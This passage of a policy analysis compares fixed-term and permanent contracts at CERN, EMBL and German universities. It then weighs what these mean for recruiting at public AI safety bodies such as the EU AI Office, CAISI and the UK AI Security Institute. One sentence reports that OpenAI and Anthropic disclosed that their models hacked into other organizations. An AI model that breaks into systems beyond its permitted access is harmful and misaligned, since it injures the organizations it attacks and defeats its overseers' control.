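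The last reason was cost. Every recruit brings fixed costs for recruitment, moving and settling in, and the payment at the end of the contract. Over 40 years, CERN would pay these costs eight times for a post whose holders each stay five years, and five times if they each stay eight.

By the same arithmetic, CERN gave up some of the posts' training value, since eight people would gain experience in the five-year post and only five in the other. None of the five reasons concerns training young people or bringing in recent knowledge, both aims in the preamble. The growth of the graduate program may have made up for this by moving much of the training into another tier. If so, CERN now uses limited staff contracts more as a long trial for permanent work than as training.

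The new limit took effect on 31 March 2015. CERN told staff that it expected to grant only a few extensions that year, so most people could not count on reaching the eight-year maximum.

### The yearly competition

Until 2009, CERN normally considered all staff members for an indefinite contract during their fourth year. Since then they have had to apply for particular posts, and they may apply to any department. CERN (2009) promised to open posts at least twice a year. The competition now takes place once a year, and a person can try more than once. For 2024, CERN's *Information session for candidates* (2024) set out the steps:

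1. A head of department proposed a permanent post, and the Director-General decided whether to open it.
2. CERN published the job titles and grades in July and the full notices on 1 August. Candidates had until noon on 30 August to send a CV and one page on their motivation and present work.
3. CERN drew up a shortlist of people whose skills, qualifications or experience matched the notice. They had to supply their last three performance reports and two references, and CERN advised against asking their supervisor, who had already reported on them.
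4. Between mid-September and December, a review board interviewed each person for 45 minutes. The candidate gave a talk of up to 15 minutes in English or French, and then answered questions in both languages.
5. The board made a recommendation, and the Director-General took the decision.

The board includes a chair from a standing panel and people from human resources and the department with the vacancy. It can add experts from other departments and set written or practical tests. It judges whether candidates can do the job and whether they have the potential to contribute to CERN's mission in the long term. Referees must also give an opinion on this and name at least one area in which the candidate should develop.

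Heads of department have considerable influence over the result. They propose the posts and send people to the board, and according to CERN's *Indefinite Contract* they also propose the panel members, whom the Director-General appoints. EMBL, by contrast, relies on outside scientists to review its group leaders. CERN's method makes sense for jobs that few outsiders understand, but it would worry someone who thinks permanent staff tend to pick people like themselves.

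The rules on who may apply matter as much as the interview. Candidates must have passed probation, and their current contract must run until at least 31 December of the competition year. Suppose two people join the staff on 1 November 2025, one for two years and the other for five, and both pass probation by the next summer. The first can compete only in 2026, because her contract ends two months too early for the 2027 competition. The second can compete every year from 2026 to 2029. An extension would give either of them more chances, but the length of the first contract, which CERN sets before seeing them work, has a large effect on their prospects.

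Candidates must also be citizens of a member state. CERN recruits staff from its associate member states, which take part on more limited terms, and both 2025 staff advertisements welcome their citizens, but those citizens can't compete for permanent posts. For them CERN's system works much like EMBL's, with a limit of eight years instead of nine. They must leave however good their work is, unless their country becomes a full member or they become citizens of a member state. The permanent post must also be at the candidate's present grade or higher, so no one can accept a lower grade in exchange for job security.

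Competition may affect how colleagues treat each other. In 2024 CERN warned candidates that the process could be challenging, citing the energy it takes and relations with their team, though it also encouraged them to use it to take stock of their careers, whatever the result. Two engineers who share an office may want the same post, and each may have reason not to teach the other too much. Kafatos thought that turnover made people at EMBL help each other, and one reason could be that they had no permanent job to compete for. No study seems to compare the two laboratories on this point.

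### The ceiling and the odds

CERN's ceiling on indefinite contracts is its nearest equivalent to EMBL's nine-year rule. EMBL makes few exceptions, while CERN keeps many people permanently but limits their number. A head of department can argue that an engineer is irreplaceable, but if the ceiling holds, CERN can keep her permanently only when there is room for another indefinite contract.

In 2024, CERN told candidates only that the number of posts was limited and the process competitive. A simple model gives some idea of the odds. Let *L* be the number of staff on limited contracts and *I* the number on indefinite ones, and let *t* and *T* be the average number of years that people spend on each. If the totals stay constant, *L*/*t* people join each year, and *I*/*T* permanent posts fall vacant. Since everyone starts on a limited contract, the share of recruits who eventually win a permanent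 post is

(*I*/*L*) × (*t*/*T*).

At CERN, the ratio of staff on indefinite contracts to staff on limited ones (*I*/*L*) is about 65/35. If people spent an average of five years on limited contracts and 25 on indefinite ones, about 37% of recruits would win a permanent post. These lengths are illustrative, but they show how a laboratory can have mostly permanent staff while most of its recruits leave. If the average time on limited contracts rose from five years to seven, fewer recruits would compete for the same vacancies, and the share winning a permanent post would rise to about 52%.

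Even if the totals stay constant, vacancies may come unevenly. If only half the usual number of permanent staff left while a recruit was eligible, and CERN kept to its ceiling, the odds in the first example would fall to about 19%. CERN foresaw roughly this problem in 2014. A recruit's chances therefore depend partly on the ages of her senior colleagues, which she may not know. Most recruits at EMBL know when they sign that they will have to leave, but a person at CERN who expects to win a permanent post may put off looking for another job until it's too late to find a good one.

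### What the tribunal decided

Some staff members challenged CERN's contract policy before the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization. According to the CERN Staff Association's *Tu patere legem quam ipse fecisti* (2010), the tribunal upheld the policy itself in two judgments in February 2009, although the Staff Association thought it could lead to injustice in individual cases.

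A year later, on 3 February 2010, another staff member won his case. CERN's administration had told him it would consider his application for six permanent posts, but considered it for only one. The tribunal relied on the principle in the article's Latin title, that an authority must follow its own rules until it changes them. It quashed the Director-General's decision and awarded the man compensation, but did not give him his job back.

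The judgments are compatible, as the CERN Staff Association pointed out. CERN may employ people for a limited time and keep only some of them, but it has to run the selection as it said it would. The association presented the 2010 ruling as narrow, even though it had supported the complainant and was pleased with the result. It regretted that the tribunal had not reinstated him. Someone who wins such a case may get money and an admission that the process was wrong, but still have to leave.

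CERN had changed the procedure by then. Since August 2009 candidates have applied for posts chosen from a published list, which makes it harder for CERN to consider them for fewer posts than they expected. Even so, losing candidates can dispute many more decisions in a competition than under a fixed limit, from the shortlist to the choice of board members. A new international laboratory that copied CERN would need clear written rules for the competition from the start, and staff with the time to follow them every year.

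## The case for permanent research staff

Staff who lose CERN's yearly competition may have done their jobs well for years, and supporters of permanent staffing think that sending them away is bad for the laboratory as well as for them. The CERN Staff Association made this case in 2012 and 2013, when CERN was about to open far fewer permanent posts. German researchers have made a similar case against their country's law on academic contracts.

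### What CERN's staff objected to

According to the CERN Staff Association's *An unsatisfactory contract policy* (2012), contract policy had been one of the staff's top priorities for 15 years. The association argued that people are loyal and motivated when they can see a future at their workplace, and that uncertainty leads to anxiety, conflict and health problems. CERN kept recruits uncertain about their future there for almost five years, even when their work was completely satisfactory. The association relied on its surveys of staff priorities and cited no health data, so its claim about health problems is plausible but untested.

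The odds of staying were also getting worse. Managers wanted to keep indefinite contracts below 75% of staff contracts, and the share had already reached 73%. The ceiling that they promised the Council in June 2012 was about 1,750, and retirements, which open most permanent posts under such a ceiling, had fallen from 116 in 2008 to 49 in 2012. The CERN Staff Association's *Excellence* (2013) contrasts the managers' forecast, that about 40% of people on limited contracts would win a permanent post, with a rate above 60% in all but two of the previous 12 years. The association itself expected less than 30% in the next round. CERN had recruited 585 staff in three years, and even at 40% about 350 of them would have to go. (The association wrote "almost 400", which is a little high.)

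The proposed remedy was for CERN to label each post as short-term or long-term when advertising it. People in short-term posts would have to leave them within three years, but could apply for any long-term post that came up. People in long-term posts would also start on three-year contracts, but could apply for indefinite ones from their second year and would get them unless their performance was unsatisfactory.

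Even the staff's representatives accepted some planned turnover, and much of their complaint was about uncertainty. That complaint applies less to EMBL's fixed limit, because staff know the date in advance, but knowing the date doesn't help someone who can't find another job. The staff association had to intervene for people aged almost 50 or older who had worked at CERN for decades and had very little chance of finding work elsewhere.

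### Experienced staff and what they cost

The association's other main argument was that CERN could not run safely or well without experienced people. Between 2002 and 2012, the number of users rose from 5,912 to 10,823 and the number of fellows from 215 to 540, while the staff stayed at about 2,500. Staff had to train and supervise the newcomers as well as maintain the accelerators. The more a laboratory relies on visitors and fellows for new ideas, the more it needs people who know the place well enough to teach them.

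The association pointed out that in early 2013 CERN adjusted the LHC to collide protons with heavy ions in only a few days, and it credited the close-knit teams that had built and run the machine. Those teams probably included many people on limited contracts, who made up over a quarter of the staff. Their success is good evidence that CERN needed experienced people, but it doesn't show how many of them had to be permanent. CERN partly conceded the point about experience when it lengthened its limited contracts in 2015.

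The association also challenged the belief that permanent staff cost more. It compared someone who leaves after five years with someone who gets an indefinite contract and stays for 35. It measured costs in multiples of the person's fifth-year salary.

| | Leaves after 5 years | Stays 35 years |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 6.00 salaries | 42.60 salaries |
| Effective working time | 4.20 years | 34.5 years |
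| Cost per effective year | 1.43 salaries | 1.24 salaries |

The costs include four months of a senior colleague's time for coaching. Effective working time excludes about five months of initial training and the time spent preparing for the competition. For the person who leaves, the costs also include an end-of-contract payment and unemployment benefits, and effective working time also excludes time spent looking for another job. The permanent employee earns more as she gets older, but CERN pays the fixed costs only once.

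The result depends heavily on the five-year limit that CERN had then. On the same assumptions, someone who left after eight years would cost about 1.25 salaries per effective year, almost the same as the permanent employee. The association also assumed that the permanent employee would train once in 35 years, though she would have to retrain as CERN's machines changed. Its figures are a good argument against short stays, but they give little reason to prefer 35 years to eight.

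According to more recent material from the association, *Careers and attractiveness / retention of talent at CERN* (Evrard, 2025), fewer than 2% of staff resign each year, although the rate has been rising. If 2% resigned each year, about 85% of a group of recruits would still be there after eight years, so who leaves CERN depends far more on the contract rules than on outside offers.

Few CERN staff resign, even though Swiss high-tech companies pay more. In a seminar for CERN's staff association, *Does the five-yearly review at CERN guarantee the laboratory's attractiveness?*, Evrard (2025) put the average pay gap at 41% in 2010, 31% in 2015 and 9% in 2021, and noted that CERN had not raised salaries across the board to catch up since 2000. Permanent contracts may be one reason people stay, along with the benefits, the setting and the physics. The association lists contract policy among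 the best incentives for attracting and keeping staff, but ranks competitive pay first.

CERN has also surveyed people from member states with few nationals on its staff. Some suggested awarding indefinite contracts more quickly, and some doubted whether anyone over 35 should still apply for a temporary post. Evrard doesn't say how many held either view. A public AI safety body that wants experienced engineers would have to recruit people over 35 too.

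### The German dispute

The national systems that EMBL counts on to employ its leavers don't always have permanent jobs to offer. At universities in Germany, where EMBL has its headquarters, only about one in five academic staff below the rank of professor had a permanent contract, according to a summary by ZWM (2026), a center for research management, of the 2022 evaluation of the law on fixed-term academic contracts. Even among those with a doctorate, 63% were on fixed terms. Researchers who become professors are over 40 on average when they are appointed, according to taz's *Prekäre Arbeitsbedingungen an Unis* (2026).

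Germany's Wissenschaftszeitvertragsgesetz of 2007 is an exception to ordinary employment law for universities and public research institutes. It lets them hire a researcher on fixed-term contracts to gain qualifications, for up to six years before the doctorate and six years after it, with extra time for those who have children. It also lets them hire her on outside money for as long as a grant pays for most of her post, even after the twelve years have run out. The German limit is therefore much weaker than EMBL's.

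The research ministry defended the law in 2018 with a short video about Hanna, a fictional biologist. The narrator said that turnover promotes innovation, and that fixed terms stop one generation from clogging up all the posts so that younger scientists get their chance. In June 2021 three academics, Amrei Bahr, Kristin Eichhorn and Sebastian Kubon, responded with the hashtag #IchBinHanna ("I am Hanna"). Thousands of researchers used it to describe their own careers, often listing their ages, children and number of contracts. The ministry took the video down, but by then the dispute centered on the argument about blocked posts.

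Proposals to change the limit were also contentious. In March 2023 the ministry proposed cutting the period after the doctorate from six years to three, so that people would learn sooner whether they could stay. Researchers objected that a shorter limit without more permanent jobs would only make them leave sooner, and the ministry withdrew the proposal within days. A later draft failed because the governing parties disagreed about when universities should have to commit to keeping researchers permanently.

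The present government did not address that question. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Befristungsrechts im Wissenschaftsbereich* (2026) keeps the limit of six years before the doctorate and six after it. It sets a normal minimum length for first contracts of three years before the doctorate and two after, and gives people on grant money the right to make up time lost to parental leave or caring for relatives. taz reports that the head of the university rectors' conference was glad the government had kept the limit. Germany's Science Council, which advises the federal and state governments, had wanted researchers to know their career prospects within two to three years of the doctorate.

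The Bundestag passed the reform on 12 November 2026, but it isn't in force yet. *Befristeter Arbeitsvertrag* (2026), on an advice site for employees, explains that the reform takes effect on the first day of the sixth month after its official publication and that existing contracts stay under the old rules. Employers can still offer contracts shorter than the minimum lengths if they can justify them, although some news reports present the minimums as compulsory.

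Critics say that the reform leaves the main problem untouched. Die Junge Akademie, an academy of younger scholars, warned at the draft stage in its *Kommentar zum Referentenentwurf des BMFTR zur Reform des WissZeitVG* (2026) that the reform might merely prolong insecurity unless it included binding career paths and targets for permanent posts. The education union GEW wants to abolish the law, and more than 73,000 people have signed a petition for its abolition, according to the news aggregator Head Topics' *Wissenschaftszeitvertragsgesetz*.

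The German experience is a warning about what happens when nearly every employer rotates its staff and few offer a job afterwards, but it is weaker evidence about a single laboratory with a clear limit. About a third of German university contracts ran for less than a year, according to Haufe's *Geplante Änderungen des Befristungsrechts im Wissenschaftsbereich*, whereas an EMBL group leader starts with a five-year contract. Many German researchers also had part-time posts they hadn't asked for, and ZWM reports that part-time staff worked on average 13 hours a week more than their contracts required. Some of the distress behind #IchBinHanna would therefore have remained without the twelve-year limit.

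### Whether security changes the research

Several parties to the German dispute believe that scientists with insecure jobs do worse science. In the explanation of its bill, the government says that current practice damages researchers' willingness to take risks, among other things. The German political science association says in the Lobbyregister (2026), where lobbyists declare their positions to the Bundestag, that short contracts hold back innovative research. It wants to keep the special law but add more permanent posts.

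The best-known test of this idea is *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso. It compared two ways of funding biomedical research in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, chose scientists rather than projects, funded them for five years and let them change direction. Its first review was lenient, and scientists it dropped got two more years of funding to wind down their work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, usually funded projects described in advance, for three to five years, and was much less forgiving of disappointing results.

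The foundation picked outstanding people, so simply comparing them with other scientists would have overstated the effect of appointment. The economists therefore compared 73 of its investigators, appointed in the mid-1990s, with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mainly on the NIH. They gave more weight to the prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of the investigators, and measured how each group's output changed. Appointment raised the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. Merely picking people who were about to succeed would not easily explain these additional failures.

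This is fairly good evidence that time and tolerance of failure lead scientists to take more risks, but weak evidence for permanent posts. The foundation appointed the investigators for a fixed term and could end their appointments after a review. They also received more money and prestige than the others, and the committee may have noticed promise that publication records didn't reveal. EMBL gives group leaders five years of core funding without their needing outside grants. These terms look more like the foundation's than the NIH's, so a supporter of the nine-year cap could cite this study as easily as an opponent could.

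*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2025), by Giorgio Tripodi, Xiang Zheng, Yifan Qian and colleagues, followed more than 12,000 American academics in 15 disciplines before and after they got tenure, the university form of a permanent post. Publication rates rose steeply and peaked just before tenure. Afterwards they stayed high in laboratory subjects such as biology and chemistry, but fell substantially in subjects such as mathematics and sociology. Because the academics kept the same profession and usually the same employer, the change in job security is easier to separate from other changes than it is in the study of the Howard Hughes investigators.

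Their work also became more novel after tenure, as defenders of permanent posts would expect, but fewer of their papers were highly cited. Whether that is a good trade depends on the laboratory's purpose. A researcher who spends five years on a new way to detect deception in AI models, and fails, may still have done something useful that no company would have paid for. Someone who runs established tests on each new model has less need for the freedom that tenure gives.

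Age might explain part of the change but probably not all of it, because the break followed the year of tenure even among people at the same stage of their careers. A more serious limitation here is that everyone in the study had won a permanent post, so the results don't show how those people would have worked if they had known from the start that they must leave after nine years. The peak just before tenure is more relevant to CERN, where people on limited contracts also work toward a decision about their future and may choose projects that will be finished in time for the review board.

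### Who a tester needs to please

Suppose a researcher at a public AI safety body finds that a new model helps users write malware, and the company disputes the result. If her contract ends in 18 months and that company is one of a handful that would hire her, she has a reason to accept its explanation. This can influence her even if nobody offers her a job or threatens her. With a permanent post, she could publish the finding without ever needing the company to hire her.

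Other institutions also use job security to protect independent judgment. Federal judges in the United States serve for life, partly so that they don't need to please whoever might appoint or employ them next. Tenure protects professors whose conclusions annoy their universities or the companies that fund them. For a laboratory whose main product is judgments about powerful companies, independence may be a better argument for permanent staff than motivation or cost. EMBL's founders did not need to consider this argument.

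But a permanent post removes only the need to find another employer, and the researcher may still want to move, especially if the company would pay her several times as much. A permanent contract would therefore do more to prevent favoritism toward prospective employers among officials who fear unemployment than among those who want higher pay, though how often such favoritism occurs is a separate question.

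A permanent job could also make her more dependent on her employer. People surveyed at CERN said their jobs were so specialized that moving into industry afterwards was hard. If a minister wanted a result toned down, a permanent employee with a pension to protect and few other options might be easier to pressure than someone who planned to leave next year anyway. Job security wouldn't give her the right to publish, either. If a government ordered its institute to keep test results private, as has reportedly happened at CAISI, permanent staff would have to obey or resign like everyone else.

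A long term without renewal can also protect independence, if people have somewhere safe to go afterwards. Judges on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court serve for up to twelve years and can't be reappointed, so they don't need to please anyone to win a second term. Most are well established by the time they leave, and many can return to a university chair or retire on a pension. A 38-year-old specialist in testing AI models has neither option.

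By this reasoning, CERN's limited contracts would put a tester in the worst position. She would depend on her head of department to propose a permanent post, and on the companies to hire her if she didn't get it. A laboratory that wanted both independence and competition for permanent posts could reduce the problem by deciding early who gets one, perhaps after two or three years.

### Blocked posts

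The German ministry's arithmetic is correct, since a nine-year cap lets several people hold a post in the time one permanent researcher would hold it.

Turnover doesn't create research jobs, though. It shares the same number among more people, each for less time. That is fair if those who leave can use what they have learned. In Germany, many have instead had to leave research in their late thirties or forties, after the public has paid to train them. Hanna would have got her chance because someone else had left, and then lost it when she had to leave in turn.

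The Staff Association's own figures are good evidence of how permanent posts can fill up. The association wanted to raise the permanent share from 75% to 80%. With a ceiling of 2,250 staff, this would have created about 112 posts, roughly as many as retirements opened up in two years. Once those were filled, newcomers would again have had to wait for someone to leave.

There are also signs of staleness. The improvements people suggested in CERN's survey included more motivation for staff over 55, more modern technology for engineers and technicians, and less rigid structures. These are impressions, but they are what a critic of permanent posts would predict. The decline in highly cited papers after tenure also suggests staleness.

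A laboratory can counter some of this without dismissing anyone. It can recruit people of different ages, so that they don't all retire together, and make clear that a permanent contract doesn't entitle anyone to work on the same subject for life. It can also keep a steady flow of fellows and visitors, as CERN does. The association argued that the permanent share should be calculated with fellows included, which would have reduced it to about 60%. Including them is reasonable if the aim is to train people for the member states, but their turnover doesn't open permanent jobs for people who want to stay, and fellows rarely decide what the laboratory works on.

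CERN's posts became blocked because its staff hardly ever resign, but an AI safety laboratory might not have this problem. If a tenth of its permanent staff left each year for better-paid jobs, its posts would turn over almost as fast as under a nine-year cap that everyone served in full. But companies would hire the people they wanted most, and the laboratory would keep the others until they retired.

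## Whether fixed terms help or hurt recruitment in AI safety

Fixed terms might deter good researchers from joining a public AI safety body. Some EMBL staff thought its time limits kept senior scientists away, and CERN found that career prospects were a significant reason people declined its offers. Yet both laboratories promise recruits more time than most public AI safety bodies do. An EMBL group leader starts with a five-year contract, while a technology specialist at the European Union's AI Office is guaranteed only one year.

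### Contracts on offer in 2025 and 2026

The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces the EU's law on AI. In July 2026 the Commission invited technology specialists, lawyers and support staff to apply for jobs there, mainly in the two units that handle compliance and AI safety (European Commission, 2026). Recruits get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend up to six years in total.

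The six-year cap applies beyond the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Administrative Assistant* (2026), contract staff can generally spend at most six years in any EU institution. The Commission counts as one institution, so someone who had spent six years at the AI Office presumably couldn't move to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, which also employs AI specialists, on the same kind of contract. The Commission gives some contract staff indefinite contracts in its offices, agencies and representations. Despite its name, the AI Office doesn't seem to qualify, because it is a directorate inside an ordinary department.

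The one-year start looks like a choice. The Joint Research Centre's *Project Officer, Artificial Intelligence Applied to Operations Management and Horizontal Activities* (2026) offers the same type of contract with the same six-year limit, but starts with three years. The European Commission (2025) has also recruited temporary agents for the AI Office, in grades from recent graduates to experienced managers, so senior people can also join that way.

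CAISI recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article reprinted by ABC News. In February 2026 it used NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) to recruit people to assess the most advanced models. NIST could extend the appointment up to four years without a new competition. It could also require a trial year, after which the recruit would lose her job unless she had written certification that keeping her advanced the public interest. NIST may weigh its own needs as well as her performance, so she could do excellent work and still lose her job because priorities had changed.

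NIST offered the same terms for a cybersecurity specialist post, but would consider only people who already held a top-level clearance for classified intelligence. Most such people probably work for the government or its contractors, and some would have to leave a permanent job for one limited to four years. CAISI also takes people who stay employed elsewhere. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited guest researchers and collaborators from nonprofits.

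In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, advertised a post for 12 to 24 months, as a temporary job, a loan from elsewhere in government or a secondment. It was filling the post without the civil service's usual open competition, so it may have had to accept a short term in order to hire quickly. Its June 2026 advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, lists the salary, benefits and six selection stages but no end date. The institute may have moved to open-ended employment, or it may tell candidates the term later. It still takes people on secondment and on consulting contracts, according to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*.

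The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, competes with AI safety bodies for some of the same people, though it isn't one itself. In June 2026 it advertised a two-year post open only to candidates eligible for Developed Vetting, a high level of security clearance that usually requires at least ten years' residence in the UK. In August it advertised another fixed-term post, to study how AI could protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

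Pay varies as much as contract length does. The AI Office range below comes from job postings that Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in autumn 2025. The other figures come from the employers' notices.

| Employer | First contract | Longest stay | Advertised yearly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 1 year | 6 years | About $55,000–120,000 |
| Joint Research Centre | 3 years | 6 years | About €53,000–77,000 |
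| CAISI | Possible trial year | 4 years without a new competition | $121,785–197,200 |
| UK institute, 2024 | 1–2 years | Not advertised | £85,000–135,000 |
| UK institute, 2026 | Not advertised | Not advertised | £65,000–145,000 |
| Alan Turing Institute | 2 years | Not advertised | £45,505–51,465 |

### Who managed to hire

The UK institute grew quickly in its first years, which suggests that short contracts did not put people off. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. The AI Office, which opened a year later and could keep people for up to six years, had just over 125 staff and had not yet found a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser.

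The people Transformer interviewed blamed the AI Office's hiring difficulties on low pay, the rule that staff must be EU citizens, pressure to balance nationalities, and a hiring process that took several months. Some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Nobody in the article mentioned the length of the contracts, but this is only weak evidence that length doesn't matter, because the interviewees were politicians, consultants and researchers, not people who had turned the AI Office down.

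The UK institute paid more and could hire almost any nationality for technical work, and its chair credited its freedom from ordinary bureaucracy. Any of these could explain the difference. The comparison does show that a public body can recruit well on short contracts if it gets enough other things right.

The AI Office has grown since, but its safety unit is still small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff when the Office gained the power to enforce the rules on those models in August 2026. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on Politico, puts the number at 37 and adds that the unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. The job then went to a long-serving EU official with no direct experience of AI safety.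 AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports an expansion by 38 people, who may well be the same team. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 staff.

In the United States, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams, none of them hiring. ABC News reports that the center has lost staff, that its director was out within days of being hired in April, and that his successor resigned after a few months. A candidate would probably worry more about this instability than about a four-year limit, since job security depends on the employer's stability as well as the contract's length. The UK institute's careers page also listed no open technical posts in late November, though outsiders can't tell whether the institute had filled them or paused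 recruitment.

### Who finds a short post easier to accept

The best argument for short posts is that they can attract people who already have a job they want to keep. For example, a professor who studies how to detect deception in AI models might take two years' leave from her university to work in government, but turn down a permanent government job because she would have to resign her chair.

The UK institute says it offers early access to several companies' models, influence on policy and freedom from pressure to build products. A researcher can get most of this in a post of two or three years, and the experience will probably make her more employable afterwards. A fixed term also lets the employer take more risks, such as hiring someone with an unusual background after a few interviews, because a bad hire will leave when the contract ends.

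But someone who wants a short stay can take a permanent post and resign after two years, and she can remain if she changes her mind. A fixed term therefore helps recruitment only where it brings something a permanent contract couldn't. A university might agree to release the professor only if it knows when she will return, or the civil service might allow faster hiring or higher pay for temporary staff. Both are plausible, but a body should check whether they apply to it before giving up the chance to keep people.

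Leave from a company raises a different problem, because an engineer on leave from a frontier company would be testing either her employer's models or those of its rivals, and both the institute and the rivals would have reason to object. An AI safety body could avoid this by copying CERN's rule against borrowing staff from commercial firms, but it would then recruit its short-term staff mainly from universities, nonprofits and other parts of government.

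### Program managers and the plans for a "CERN for AI"

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, is the best-known public employer that recruits senior people for short stays. Its program managers usually serve three to five years. They pick hard problems, find and fund teams in universities and companies to do the research, and cancel the projects that aren't working. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) copied the idea and also appoints its program directors for limited terms.

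The job of a DARPA program manager attracts people partly because it gives them a large budget and unusual freedom for a few years. It suits a limited term because most of the expertise belongs to the teams the manager funds, and they keep it when she leaves. Researchers who test models for the UK institute do the technical work themselves, so no outside team has their skills when they leave. DARPA is therefore a good model for the institute's grant managers, but a much weaker one for its researchers.

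*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar division. The plan, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, describes a European laboratory that would build trustworthy general-purpose AI and cost €30–35 billion in its first three years. Much of the work would follow DARPA's model. A candidate for program director would have three months to refine and defend a proposal, and the program would then run for five to seven years with partners across Europe.

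For sensitive research, such as cybersecurity work that attackers could reuse, Petropoulos and colleagues want teams inside the laboratory, because some problems need people who work together for a long time and because outside partners would make secrets harder to keep. In-house teams suit the testing of unreleased models better than the DARPA model does. Their time limit also applies to programs, and is longer than a DARPA manager usually stays, so under DARPA's terms many directors would leave before their programs ended.

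Hoos and Irgens, the board chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, argue that a CERN for AI should copy the real CERN more closely. One of the six features they admire is that scientists come "for shorter or longer periods" and then take what they have learned back to their home institutions, research groups and companies.

This describes CERN's users, who keep their jobs at home, but not most of its staff, who have permanent contracts. The argument therefore supports visits and secondments, but is little help in deciding whether a laboratory should make its own employees leave. Hoos and Irgens also value CERN's treaty because it provides stable money for decades. A laboratory with such funding could promise long careers more credibly than CAISI can with a budget that Congress sets each year.

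In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposes a single civilian project in which many companies and countries would develop advanced AI together. He points out that the best safety engineer can now help only one of the competing projects, which may not be the most advanced. He also notes that companies find it hard to keep secrets when people move so often between them, and suggests that staff might each know only part of the project's methods. Both points favor long stays, because the project would want to keep the best people once it had gathered them, and each departure would put some of its secrets at risk.

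### What an end date costs in mid-career

A 40-year-old engineer who leaves a company for a public body takes a pay cut. If the job is temporary, she also gives up job security, and she may have to move her family. To join the AI Office, she would move to Brussels for a job guaranteed for one year. If she needed six months to find another job, she would have to start looking halfway through the contract unless the Commission told her early that it would extend it.

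Fixed terms may be worse for people from abroad. The UK institute sponsors visas for technical staff, which gives it an advantage over the AI Office and CAISI, which can hire only EU and US citizens respectively. But a foreign researcher whose right to live in Britain depends on her job might have to leave when the job ends. Going back to contracts of one or two years would undermine one of the institute's main strengths in recruitment.

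The table shows how much the length of the limit matters. It uses the formula and illustrative quit rates from the first section to calculate the share of recruits who would still be on staff when each limit arrived.

| Limit | 10% resign each year | 25% resign each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 81% | 56% |
| 4 years | 66% | 32% |
| 6 years | 53% | 18% |
| 9 years | 39% | 8% |

If a quarter of staff resigned each year, a nine-year cap like EMBL's would hardly deter a sensible candidate, because few recruits would stay long enough to reach it. A two-year limit like the one in the UK institute's 2024 contract would force out more than half of recruits.

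Short terms probably also change who applies. People who are sure of another job worry least about an end date, and in this field that job is often at a frontier company. People who want a long career in public service, or who doubt that a company would hire them after they had criticized its models, have more reason not to apply. A public body could fill all its posts on one-year contracts and still miss the people it most needed, and it couldn't detect this by counting applicants.

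### Whether the pace of AI matters

Supporters of turnover can argue that AI skills go out of date too quickly for long contracts. In June 2026, for example, the UK institute wanted every recruit to be able to build and supervise AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human help. Its list of research topics included how models recognize that they are being tested. Few employers would have asked for either when the institute opened in 2023.

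The risks have changed too. A tester who signed a two-year contract in July 2024 would have left in July 2026. AP reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that month that their models had hacked into other organizations.

This is good evidence that the work changes quickly, but not that the laboratory should replace its staff. Turnover brings in current skills only if outsiders are more up to date than insiders. At CERN or EMBL they may be, since methods develop in hundreds of other laboratories. But the UK institute's researchers test models before release and can read records of the models' reasoning from several companies. An academic who replaced one of them would usually know less about the latest systems. A recruit from a frontier company would know more, particularly about how models are trained, but the institute can hire such people whenever it has a vacancy. Training existing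 staff might be cheaper than replacing them.

A nine-year contract that starts in 2026 ends in 2035, and many forecasters expect AI to transform research before then, perhaps including the testing of AI. The UK institute is only about three years old, so if it had adopted EMBL's nine-year cap when it opened, nobody would have to leave until 2032. Until then, the cap would work almost exactly like permanent employment. The choice that affects recruitment now is between guaranteeing one or two years and guaranteeing five or more.

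If nobody knows whether testers will still have work in 2031, the government will hesitate to promise them permanent jobs, but testers will value that promise more. The government can bear the risk of the work ending more easily than a tester can, since it can retrain testers or move them to another department. If it won't offer permanent posts, it could give them some of the same protection by promising, for instance, a year's notice or a substantial payment when the contract ends.

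### The missing evidence

None of these bodies appears to publish how many candidates decline its offers or how refusals vary with contract length, but CERN asked people why they turned it down. A public AI safety body could do the same and record each candidate's age, current employer and the length of contract offered. Exit interviews wouldn't be enough, because they miss people who never joined.

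Comparing recruitment across employers can't isolate the effect of contract length, because pay and nationality rules also differ. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre come closest to a fair comparison, because the Commission uses the same type of contract for both, and the contracts differ only in the length of the first period. But the jobs also differ, and the locations may too.

An experiment would be better. For similar posts at the same pay, a body could randomly offer terms of two years or five, then compare how many candidates accepted and how good they were. But it would need to make about 160 offers, half of each kind, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 80% to 60%. The UK institute has only a little over 100 technical staff, so several governments would have to run the experiment together.

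A cheaper method is to offer each successful candidate a choice between a permanent post and a five-year contract at higher pay, and to vary the difference in pay from one candidate to the next. If most chose the permanent post even when the contract paid 20% more, fixed terms would clearly be making the body lose recruits or pay more to hire them.

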